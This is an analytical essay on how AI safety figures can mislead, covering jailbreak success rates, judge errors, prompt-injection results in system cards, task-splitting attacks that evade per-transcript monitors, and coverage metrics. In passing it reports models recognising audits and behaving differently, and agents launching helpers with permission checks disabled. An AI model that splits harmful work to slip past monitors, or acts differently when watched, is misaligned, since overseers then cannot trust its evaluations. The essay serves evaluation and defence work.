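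The two studies used different judges, so the small gap between 83% and 88% may not reflect a real difference. Anyone who runs an open model such as Llama 2 can set the temperature as high as they like, but people who use a company's chatbot usually can't, so repetition may help them less. Still, a new jailbreak should have to beat the plain request with the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest a stronger baseline, Best-of-N, which makes a small random change to the request each time.

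### Requests that broke no policy

An attack success rate also depends on whether the requests were harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories of behaviour that companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta restrict in their usage policies. In categories including adult content, models answered as many as 80% to 94% of the plain requests. One possible explanation is that the models were very unsafe.

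When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they also found that the adult category included questions about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work and how to use adult dating apps successfully. A model can answer these without violating the companies' policies, on any reasonable reading of them.

The political activities category had similar problems. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI prohibited such uses. But Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten requests with OpenAI's policy and judged that answering one would clearly violate it, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. An attack that succeeded on eight of the ten requests could therefore have produced at most one clear violation.

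Such requests can make a model look less safe than it is, as can the marijuana question that Souly and colleagues found. A tester therefore has to define harm before choosing the requests. The definition must be sensible as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts an answer as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". Testers could apply that rule consistently, but it would be a poor definition of harm.

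### Errors by the judge

Even with suitable requests and equal numbers of tries, the judge can distort a comparison. The effect depends on two error rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If α is the true attack success rate, the average measured rate is:

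measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to construct an example in which two systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both, but the measured rates differ by 14 percentage points. The error rates below follow from the other figures in their example:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks the judge recognises (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
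| Failed attacks it counts as successes (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Of 1,000 attacks on each system, 500 succeed. On System A, the judge recognises 380 of the successes and wrongly counts 80 failures as successes, for a total of 460. On System B, it recognises 450 and wrongly counts 150, for a total of 600. Zhang's experiment showed that rewording a judge's instructions can change a model's score. Here the judge and its instructions stay the same, and the scores differ because one system's answers are harder to grade.

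This example is artificial, but judges do make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often scored one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. Other studies found that judges can favour answers from their own model, and that measured success rates fell as answers got longer. That fall could also be a scoring error.

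Judges can also make different errors on different attacks. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to a request, which may make a model more likely to give a confused answer. Mei and colleagues found that common judges sometimes count such answers as successes. An attack could then score well by confusing the model without getting any harmful information.

If testers know both error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true success rate:

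α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System A, this gives (46% − 16%) / (76% − 16%), or 50%. But people have to grade a sample of each system's answers to find the error rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues report that jailbreak studies rarely do this separately for each model.

The correction becomes harder as models improve. Suppose a model truly fails on 0.2% of requests, and the judge flags 90% of failures but also 1% of safe answers. The measured failure rate is about 1.2%, and roughly 85% of the flagged answers are false alarms. If the developer halves the true failure rate, the measured rate drops only to 1.1%. Membership inference has the same base-rate problem.

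Repeated tries increase false alarms as well as real failures. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, a safe model would appear to fail on about 40% of requests within 50 tries and 98% within 392. A judge probably makes the same mistake on similar answers, so the increase should be smaller. For example, Huang and colleagues noticed that their judge flagged answers containing only a marker for an unknown word or the end of the text, and they filtered these out. A test that allows many tries still needs a more accurate judge than a test that allows one, or someone has to check the flagged answers by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did.

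### Prompt injection in the GPT-6 Astra card

These problems are easier to catch when a developer explains how it counted. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra explains more than many papers do, but its robustness results still use different units:

| Test | What counts as one case | Attempts | Result |
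|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated prompt injections | One query to the model | One | 99.79% resisted |
| Prompt injections from Gray Swan, an AI security company | One scenario | Up to 15 | 8.5% succeeded |
| Adaptive jailbreaks over several turns | All n attempts together | Varies | A curve of resistance against n |

Repeated attempts can't explain the whole gap between the first two results. A resistance of 99.79% means that attacks succeeded on 0.21% of queries. If every attack had that chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.9979^15 of the time, or about 3.1%. This is well below 8.5%, and it is the most that repetition could produce with the same mix of attacks, because the rate is highest when every attack has the same chance of success.

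The 99.79% and 8.5% also come from different attacks on different tasks, possibly with different protections. OpenAI generated the attacks for its internal test with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and used the same approach in Astra's training. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from its prompt-injection competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It tested a version of the model with safeguards switched on.

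The two tests also give different estimates of how much Astra improved. In OpenAI's internal test, the failure rate fell eighteenfold, from 3.77%, presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 0.21%. In the Gray Swan test, it fell roughly threefold, from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5%. Training against attacks similar to those in the internal test may explain part of the difference. Both results show a real improvement, but the Gray Swan result is probably a better guide to how Astra handles attacks that OpenAI didn't generate.

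Neither figure is enough to predict what a persistent attacker could do. If someone sent the assistant 1,000 malicious emails like those in OpenAI's internal test, a failure rate of 0.21% per query could mean anywhere from a 0.21% to an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The Gray Swan result is only slightly more informative. On its own, 8.5% within 15 attempts could mean a single-attempt rate as low as 0.59%, if all scenarios are equally vulnerable, or as high as 8.5%, if a few always fail and the rest never do. OpenAI also plots the results for one and ten attempts, which help distinguish these possibilities.

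OpenAI's jailbreak test does this more fully by plotting the model's resistance across a range of attempt budgets. If resistance keeps falling as the budget grows, many requests probably have a small chance of succeeding on each attempt. If it soon levels off, the attacker has probably found the requests that work, and the model resists the rest. But the curve can't fill the gap in the prompt-injection results, because it covers only jailbreaks and OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards.

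### How Anthropic counts refusals and injections

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduces two products built on a single model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to approved organisations. A refusal rate for "the model" could therefore describe Fable, Mythos or the model without either set of safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the system card discusses harmlessness and prompt injection in separate sections.

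Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published seven weeks earlier, also reports the share of harmless answers to single messages separately from the results of longer conversations. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on single messages, mainly on requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A single combined refusal rate could have hidden all of these changes.

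Anthropic also counts unnecessary refusals, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect pass rate on harmful requests. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Someone who saw only one of those results would misjudge the model.

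For the most serious jailbreaks, Anthropic reports the severity of what testers found instead of a rate. It says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. Reporting severity avoids averaging a serious jailbreak with hundreds of trivial ones, but the result depends on how hard the testers looked.

Anthropic's prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, show how much an attack success rate can depend on the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning and no safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack had worked after 200 attempts.

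After 200 attempts, attacks on the graphical interface had still failed in more than a fifth of the cases. If all the attacks had been equally likely to work, the success rate would have reached 98% after 20 attempts. So some cases were probably much easier to attack than others, which makes Opus 4.6 more like the mixed model than the uniform one. To estimate the risk from a persistent attacker, a company needed the measured result at 200 attempts, because the single-attempt rate alone would have given too low an estimate and applying the repetition formula to it would have given one that was too high.

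A success rate can be ambiguous even when the number of attempts is reported. In a summary of the Claude Fable 5 card, Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injections in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, Fable 5's resistance is strong. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, as many as 56% of scenarios could have failed at least once. Fable 5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 2.09%, on either reading, but someone facing a persistent attacker would need very different advice depending on which reading is correct.

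OpenAI found signs of test awareness in Astra, and Anthropic has reported them in its own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a figure from the Mythos 5.2 card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored the transcripts from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more is supposed to mean that this awareness affected a particular choice. The judge gave such scores to 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

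cheema objects that Anthropic's wording leaves the true prevalence unclear, and that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The size of the effect could matter a lot. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, but the model was on its best behaviour in the 43% where it recognised the test. If all the misbehaviour came from the other 57%, the rate there would be 3.5%. The awareness could also have made the model behave worse in some tests, so nobody can correct the audit's results from the 43% alone.

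### Rates per message and per task

The repetition formula also applies when nobody is attacking, because one conversation gives a model many chances to fail. OpenAI tests Astra in long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot, and reports the share of the model's messages that follow its policies. If 99% of messages are acceptable and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 model messages has an 18% chance of including at least one bad one. If the failures are concentrated in a few conversations, the share of conversations affected could be as low as 1%. That share is probably more useful for someone in distress, but it can't be calculated from the share of acceptable messages alone.

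An agent may need hundreds of completions to finish one task, so a low rate of unsafe actions per completion can mean a much higher rate per task. Anthropic reports that certain unsafe actions by Claude Mythos 5.1, including launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a task with 200 completions would have up to a 2% chance of including such an action.

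### Hard tests and everyday failure

A failure rate on deliberately difficult cases, like the 5.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, can't be converted into an everyday rate without knowing how common such cases are:

everyday failure rate = w × failure rate on hard cases + (1 − w) × failure rate on other cases

Here w is the share of real use that resembles the hard cases. Suppose a model fails on 5% of hard cases and 0.01% of the others. If one conversation in 1,000 is hard, the everyday failure rate is about 0.015%. If one in 20 is hard, it is about 0.26%, roughly 17 times as high, even though the test results are identical. A test of only hard cases measures neither w nor the failure rate on other cases.

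OpenAI repeats this warning in several parts of the Astra card. It says its tests for users under 18 focus on difficult and unusual cases and don't estimate how often failures happen in typical use. It chose the tasks in one test of dishonesty to provoke misleading reports about coding work. It tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged an error, and it expects error rates there to be much higher than in ordinary conversations.

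Choosing cases because older models failed on them can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. For example, an old model and a new one might each fail on 1% of all requests, with unrelated failures. If a tester collects requests that the old model always fails, the old model will pass none of them and the new one about 99%. The new model will look far safer, although the two have the same overall failure rate.

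OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks has some of this bias. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data. Those prompts test whether Astra's resistance extends beyond one attacker, but they don't remove the bias against the older models. Astra also did better than earlier models on the multi-turn test, which is stronger evidence of improvement because its attackers adjust their strategy to the model they face.

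## Whether answers that pass one at a time are safe together

An attacker can ask many different questions, each harmless by itself, and combine the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step, for example to write cover letters and answer interview questions. A tester who scored those replies one by one would pass them all, because helping with a cover letter breaks no rule.

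The pass rate would be 100% even though the model had helped with a fraud. If the claim is that the model doesn't help people commit fraud, counting single answers mismeasures the denominator, because each opportunity for failure is a whole project. Privacy researchers encountered the same problem when two hospitals each released data that was at least 4-anonymous, but the two releases together exposed a patient's diagnosis.

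### Measuring what an attacker learns

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguish two kinds of adversary. A security adversary tries to make a model produce a forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question and tries to work it out from outputs that the model is allowed to give. This adversary can succeed partly, so Glukhov and colleagues measure how far the model's replies change the adversary's belief in the correct answer. If that belief is p₀ before the replies and p₁ after them:

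leakage = p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures the proportional change in belief. Multiplying by p₁ reduces the score when the attacker is still almost certain to be wrong:

| Belief before | Belief after | ln(p₁ / p₀) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the first two rows, both examples from Glukhov and colleagues, the belief grows ninefold, but only the first attacker ends up with a usable answer. The attacker in the last row had already learned most of the answer elsewhere, so the model added little. The measure therefore partly accounts for public knowledge, but the same reply can have a different score for each attacker.

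### Adding up leakage over many replies

Glukhov and colleagues then limit the leakage from a whole interaction. If an attacker asks k questions, the expected leakage from all k replies together must be at most ε, for every choice of questions and every starting belief in a stated set. Like Bayes security, the limit covers the worst starting belief but averages over the system's possible outputs.

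Nobody can check every combination of k questions, so the researchers offer a theorem that bounds the total leak using the leaks from single replies. If each reply leaks at most ε, the total is at most k × ε plus a term for how much the replies depend on one another. The researchers say this term is zero if the model's replies are fixed.

A small example shows that the theorem fails for their measure. Suppose a forbidden question has four possible answers, A to D, and an attacker thinks each is equally likely. A is correct. The model refuses to discuss A, in a way that reveals nothing, but will truthfully say that B, C or D is wrong.

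| Options ruled out | Belief in A | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0 |
| One | 33% | 0.10 |
| Two | 50% | 0.35 |
| Three | 100% | 1.39 |

Each reply leaks 0.096 on its own, so the theorem would limit the total for three replies to 0.29. The true total is nearly five times that limit. The proof fails in its last step, which sums over all possible answers, although the leakage measure counts only the forbidden ones. That step works for ordinary mutual information, which counts changes in belief about every answer. *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022), whose results inspired the theorem, used that measure.

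In this example, a developer could fix the sum by including attackers who have already ruled out two options. For them, the last reply raises the belief in A from 50% to 100% and leaks 0.69. Three times 0.69 is 2.08, which is safely above the true total. The developer would then assume the attacker already has every other piece, much as differential privacy allows for an attacker who knows every record except the target's.

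### Refusing at random

To show how a model could meet such a limit, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, the survey technique based on coin flips. The model gives its real answer with probability t and otherwise returns an empty reply, where:

t = ε / leakage from the most revealing answer

If the most revealing answer would raise an attacker's belief from 10% to 90%, and ε is 0.1, then t is 0.1/1.98, or about 5%, so the model would answer about one time in 20.

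This mechanism protects much less than the drug survey does. A Yes in the survey always leaves some doubt, because the coin might have produced it, but an attacker can easily tell a real answer from an empty one. It is closer to the hospital that published one complete record at random. An attacker who asked the same question 20 times would have about a 65% chance of getting the full answer. To keep the expected leakage from all 20 tries to 0.1, the mechanism could answer only about one time in 400, and an ordinary user with the same question would get an answer just as rarely.

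Glukhov and colleagues prove that some loss of usefulness is unavoidable, whatever mechanism the developer chooses. If a mechanism keeps leakage within ε, the amount that an ordinary user can learn from a reply is at most the sum of:

- ε
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the forbidden one
- any information in the reply that would make an attacker more confident in a harmless answer.

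Suppose a user's question has four equally likely answers, so learning the right one is worth ln 4, or 1.39. If the forbidden answer would also settle the user's question, the second term is zero. If ε is 0.1 and the third term is also zero, the user can learn at most 7% of what they wanted to know. If the two questions are unrelated, the second term is 1.39 and the theorem doesn't restrict the user. A limit on leakage about nerve agents would therefore not restrict someone asking about pasta, but it could greatly restrict a toxicologist. The theorem uses the forbidden question that gives the lowest total, so adding questions to the forbidden list can tighten the limit but not loosen it.

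### Combining models that are each safe

An attacker can also divide a task between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an attacker who chooses a model and a prompt at each turn, using everything learned so far, and wins by producing a harmful output within a set number of turns. In one test, the goal was working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded together in 43% of 300 cases, while neither succeeded in much more than 3% alone. Claude usually refused the direct request and Llama usually wasn't capable enough, but the combined attack never required Claude to produce anything harmful.

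That was the largest gain. Mistral 7B already succeeded 24% of the time alone and reached 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while Llama 2 13B reached only 4% even with Claude's help. These models are long out of date, and GPT-4 graded the results, so the rates don't predict what current models would do. But one clear case is enough to refute the assumption that models that are safe separately must be safe together.

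*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a small formal example in which two agents each have one capability and can reach a forbidden goal only by combining them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no list of individually approved agents can identify exactly which pairs are safe. Suppose several secret codes are each split between two agents, and a pair is dangerous only if its halves match. The list would have to include every agent, because mismatched pairs are harmless, but it would then also approve the matching pairs. A certifier could avoid this with a stricter list, but that would ban many harmless pairs.

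### Misuse spread over many requests

In experiments on 2024 models, Glukhov and colleagues found that an attacker who asked only indirect questions learned roughly twice as much about hazardous biology as one who used a standard jailbreak. The indirect questions also set off the safety filters less often. The advantage in chemistry was smaller, and for one of the two attacking models it could have been due to chance.

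Brown and colleagues tested newer models in 2025 on 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models usually get wrong. They compared asking for the answer directly with spreading the task over several requests:

| Model | Correct when asked directly | Correct when the task was spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 46% |
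| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 66% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 81% |

Spreading the task across several requests made the most difference for the models that refused most often. The refusal rate on direct requests is therefore least informative about this risk for the models with the highest rates.

The rise from 1% to 51% exaggerates how much GPT-5 helped. Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift as the attacker's success rate minus the success rate of a weak, unrestricted model alone. The weak model did about as well as guessing. If each question had four options, guessing would score 25%, and the uplift would be about 26 percentage points. With only 50 questions, the margin of error on the 51% is about 14 points either way.

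Attackers have already split their work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude, in a campaign against 30 targets cited in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic uncovered the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. In the paper's own tests, a weak model that could solve none of a set of hard cybersecurity challenges solved 37% to 40% of them with help from stronger agents that didn't know the overall goal. When the work was divided between accounts, a monitor that read one transcript at a time caught the attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

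Harmless answers can add to the danger even when they contain no piece of the harmful one. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers improved its performance on dangerous chemistry tasks, closing about 40% of the gap with a stronger, unrestricted model. Training on harmful answers improved performance more, so the safeguards did reduce the danger. But a tester who reviewed all the safeguarded model's answers together might still find nothing to object to.

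### What the unit of dangerous knowledge would be

Glukhov and colleagues hope that AI safety will change as privacy research did when it adopted differential privacy. That change depended on choosing a unit to protect. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a broader goal, that a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010) that no useful database can achieve this against every attacker.

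Dwork and Naor illustrate their proof with an attacker who knows that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This fact reveals little by itself, but with a database of average heights the attacker can work out her exact height. The attacker is contrived, as Dwork and Naor accept, because the proof assumes the attacker already has exactly the outside fact needed.

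Gross doesn't have to be in the database for this to work. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork explains that this observation led to a new goal of limiting the extra risk a person takes by joining the database. Differential privacy therefore doesn't count the exposure of Gross's height or the smoker Alice's health risk as a breach. Its unit is one person's data, and the epsilons for separate releases add up.

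AI developers can't narrow their goal in the same way. A person who learns from a model how to make a nerve agent is equally dangerous whichever documents the model learned from. A developer could train a model with differential privacy, so that no single document had much effect on its answers. But the model could still explain how to make the weapon if the instructions appeared in 1,000 documents, just as it could reveal a trade secret that many records share.

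The unit could instead be a capability. *Magnet* (2026) divides a harmful goal into the capabilities it requires and tracks how many of them a user has accumulated. Capabilities are easier to observe than intentions, but someone has to list the harmful goals first, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes the set of harmful intents as "unknowable in advance". Public knowledge also makes capabilities harder to count, because a textbook fact might add nothing to what a chemist can do, while a novice might need a model to find it, explain it and correct their mistakes.

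Even with a unit, the losses from separate releases might not sum to the total loss. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) studies definitions that, like Glukhov and colleagues' measure, compare an attacker's beliefs before and after a release. In one example, three people each have a secret that is independently Yes or No with equal probability. One release reveals whether the second and third people have the same secret as the first. Another gives whether the number of Yeses is odd or even. After either release alone, an attacker still has only a 50% chance of guessing any one person's secret, so the measured leakage is zero.

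Together, the releases reveal all three secrets. If the first shows that they match, they are either three Yeses or three Noes, and the second shows which. Bai and colleagues prove that, for the family of definitions they studied, losses add up reliably only if the system also satisfies conditions like those of differential privacy. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Glukhov and colleagues' measure, but the four-answer example has a milder form of the same problem. Differential privacy's rule for adding losses can't simply be applied to dangerous knowledge, because the rule depends on comparing two datasets that differ by one defined unit.

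### Tracking users over time

A company could instead record what each user has asked and refuse any request that would complete a harmful set. Database researchers tried something similar, called query auditing, which checks each new question against earlier ones. Dwork objects that the check is computationally infeasible in general and that a refusal can itself give information away. A chatbot's refusal might likewise tell an attacker that they were on the right track.

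Tracking a user's requests can still help, even without a guarantee. In Brown and colleagues' 2025 tests, the better of two classifiers raised its score from 0.71 to 0.86 when it could see the user's history, where 0.5 is chance. The other improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Both did worse when harmful requests made up a smaller share of the history, so an attacker can make detection harder by padding their history with harmless requests. The tests also assumed the company could trace every request to the right user.

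A 2026 monitor from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues looks for related requests across accounts. It caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, with almost no delay for 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as ordinary traffic grew, so it may help less at a company with hundreds of millions of users.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what any such monitor can do. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful task. They could belong to three strangers or to one attacker. If the company sees exactly the same requests and account details in both cases, no analysis of that data can distinguish them, so the company can stop the attacker only by also refusing some of the strangers.

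Sun and colleagues used 91 simulated cybersecurity tasks and 11,393 ordinary requests for the same pieces to estimate how many ordinary requests a defender would have to refuse to stop every attack. The defender must always refuse at least one necessary piece of each task. Even if the defender recognised every piece perfectly, this would mean refusing 1,998 of the ordinary requests, or 17.5%. If the defender could refuse only 1% of them, an attacker with one attempt per piece would still have about a 94% chance of completing any given task. With unlimited retries, the attacker would almost certainly succeed. None of the ten defences that Sun and colleagues tested could stop the attacks while refusing no more than 1% of these ordinary requests and 0.5% of unrelated requests.

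How high the refusal rate looks depends on the denominator. The 17.5% counts only ordinary users who ask for the same pieces as an attacker. If they make up 1% of all ordinary requests, refusing 17.5% of them would affect about 0.18% of the total. A company might accept that to prevent a catastrophic attack, although the refusals would fall on a small group who may have good reasons for asking. In practice the refusal rate would be higher, because no real defender recognises every piece.

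Sun and colleagues also find that tracking works much better when ordinary users have long-standing accounts and attackers have to use new ones, at least if attackers can't keep retrying. A company could encourage these conditions by verifying identities or charging for new accounts, but both would reduce users' privacy and exclude some people. Neither would show the company what the same person asked a competitor's model or ran on their own computer.

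## What coverage figures leave uncounted

A company that checks every request to its own chatbot could report 100% coverage, even if its users complete a harmful plan with a competitor's model. Coverage is the share of a whole, such as the lines of a program, the posts on a website or the known risks of a model, that someone has tested or monitored. People usually define the whole as something they can already count, and the most important failures may lie outside it.

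Software testing provides the best evidence on how much this matters, because researchers can plant faults in a program and count how many the tests find.

### Lines of code that the tests run

Code coverage is the share of a program that its tests run. Statement coverage counts instructions, and decision coverage counts branches, such as the two outcomes of an "if". Low coverage is a clear warning because tests can't find faults in code they never run.

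High coverage is harder to interpret. Suppose a shop means to give a discount to customers aged 65 or over, but a programmer writes "over 65" by mistake. Two tests, one with a customer of 70 and one with a customer of 30, run every line and both branches, and both pass. Coverage is 100%, but customers who are exactly 65 pay full price.

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) measured how well coverage predicts the number of faults found. The researchers drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. A tool then made thousands of small changes to each program, such as reversing a condition, to imitate faults. A set of tests detects a change if at least one test fails because of it.

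Larger sets of tests both run more code and find more faults, so coverage can look like a better guide to fault detection than it is. For a program called Apache POI, the rank correlation between statement coverage and the share of changes detected was 0.94. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 97% of pairs of test sets, the one with higher coverage also detected more changes. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets with the same number of tests, the correlation fell to between 0.46 and 0.85. For another program, Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero, meaning that the set with higher coverage detected more changes only about half the time.

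The study also shows how the choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In one example, test set A runs 50% of a program and detects 80% of the planted changes there, while test set B runs 60% and detects 70%. A tests its part of the program more thoroughly, but if the changes are spread evenly across the whole program, A detects 40% of them and B detects 42%.

Even the total number of planted faults was uncertain, because some changes don't affect what a program does. No test could detect those changes, so counting them would pad the denominator. Inozemtseva and Holmes couldn't practically check thousands of changes by hand, so they assumed that any change the developers' full set of tests missed was harmless. For Apache POI, the full set detected 17,935 of 27,565 changes, or 65%. Excluding the missed changes as harmless raised that rate to 100%. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that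 their method overestimates the number of harmless changes.

They concluded that developers should use coverage to find poorly tested code but not as a target. They also questioned a US aviation standard that requires a demanding kind of coverage for the most critical aircraft software, because stricter kinds of coverage predicted test effectiveness no better than simple ones. This criticism goes beyond their evidence, since they studied ordinary Java programs and few of their test sets reached very high coverage.

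Holmes later co-authored *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which criticised the method. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody writes tests by drawing a fixed number at random. Coverage and the number of tests also rise together, so holding one constant necessarily weakens the other's correlation with the faults found. For 231 real faults, they instead built test sets by adding one test at a time, choosing only tests that increased coverage. These sets were more likely to find the fault than random sets of the same size.

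Coverage's advantage didn't last, because once the tests had run all the code they could, adding another test could not raise coverage. Sets of tests chosen to detect planted changes kept growing and eventually found more faults. The best strategy was to choose tests by coverage first and then by planted changes. So coverage is useful for choosing which tests to add next, but reaching 100% is a poor reason to stop adding them.

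### Neurons that the tests activate

Code coverage reveals little about how well a neural network has been tested, because the same few lines of code process every input and what the network has learned is in its numerical weights. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold during testing. They reported that it was a much better measure of test thoroughness than code coverage. Three networks reached between 57.7% and 83.6% neuron coverage on a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits.

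Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. With a threshold of 0, four of the six count as active and coverage is 67%. With a threshold of 0.75, only one does, and coverage for the same network and input is 17%.

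Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They took two programs that alter images to fool a network, modified them to activate more neurons as well, and generated over 200,000 images. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and success in fooling the network, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. They claim only that neuron coverage is a bad goal for generating tests, not that it is useless.

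Other studies mostly agree. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concluded that coverage metrics were not a good indicator of fault detection. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues confirmed that searching for faults by raising coverage was less effective than standard attack methods. But they found that retraining a network on the standard attacks didn't repair the faults that the coverage-based search had found, so a weaker search can still be worth running if it finds different faults.

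Neural Coverage (NLC), one of the most prominent of the many refinements researchers have proposed, measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, rather than a share of anything. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, show that NLC has no maximum and can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests. NLC's developers addressed this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.4%.

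*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the coverage gained from inputs that made a language model fail with the coverage gained from inputs containing random noise. The difference was only 0.32%, so most of the gain came from the inputs being new, not from the failures they caused. Coverage did reflect the variety of a test set in most of the cases the paper examined.

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) was more favourable. It found that jailbreaks and ordinary requests activate noticeably different neurons, and used this difference to tell them apart with 93.6% accuracy. The method could be a useful filter for known kinds of attack, but the result doesn't show that a model with high neuron coverage in testing has few undiscovered jailbreaks.

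### The hate speech that Facebook removed

Facebook's hate speech figures show how a company can report both a high and a low percentage for much the same work. Its proactive rate is the percentage of removed hate speech that its own systems found before any user reported it. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021), the company's vice president of integrity said this rate had risen from 23.6% to over 97%.

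Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, shared internal documents that gave regulators and the press a very different impression. According to one document, reported by CNN (2021), Facebook removed as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech and less than 1% of posts that were violent or incited violence.

Both figures can be true. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 500 of them, 485 that its systems found first and 15 that users reported. The proactive rate is 485 out of 500, or 97%, but Facebook has removed only 5% of all the hate speech. If Facebook stopped acting on user reports, it would remove only 485 posts, but the proactive rate would rise to 100%.

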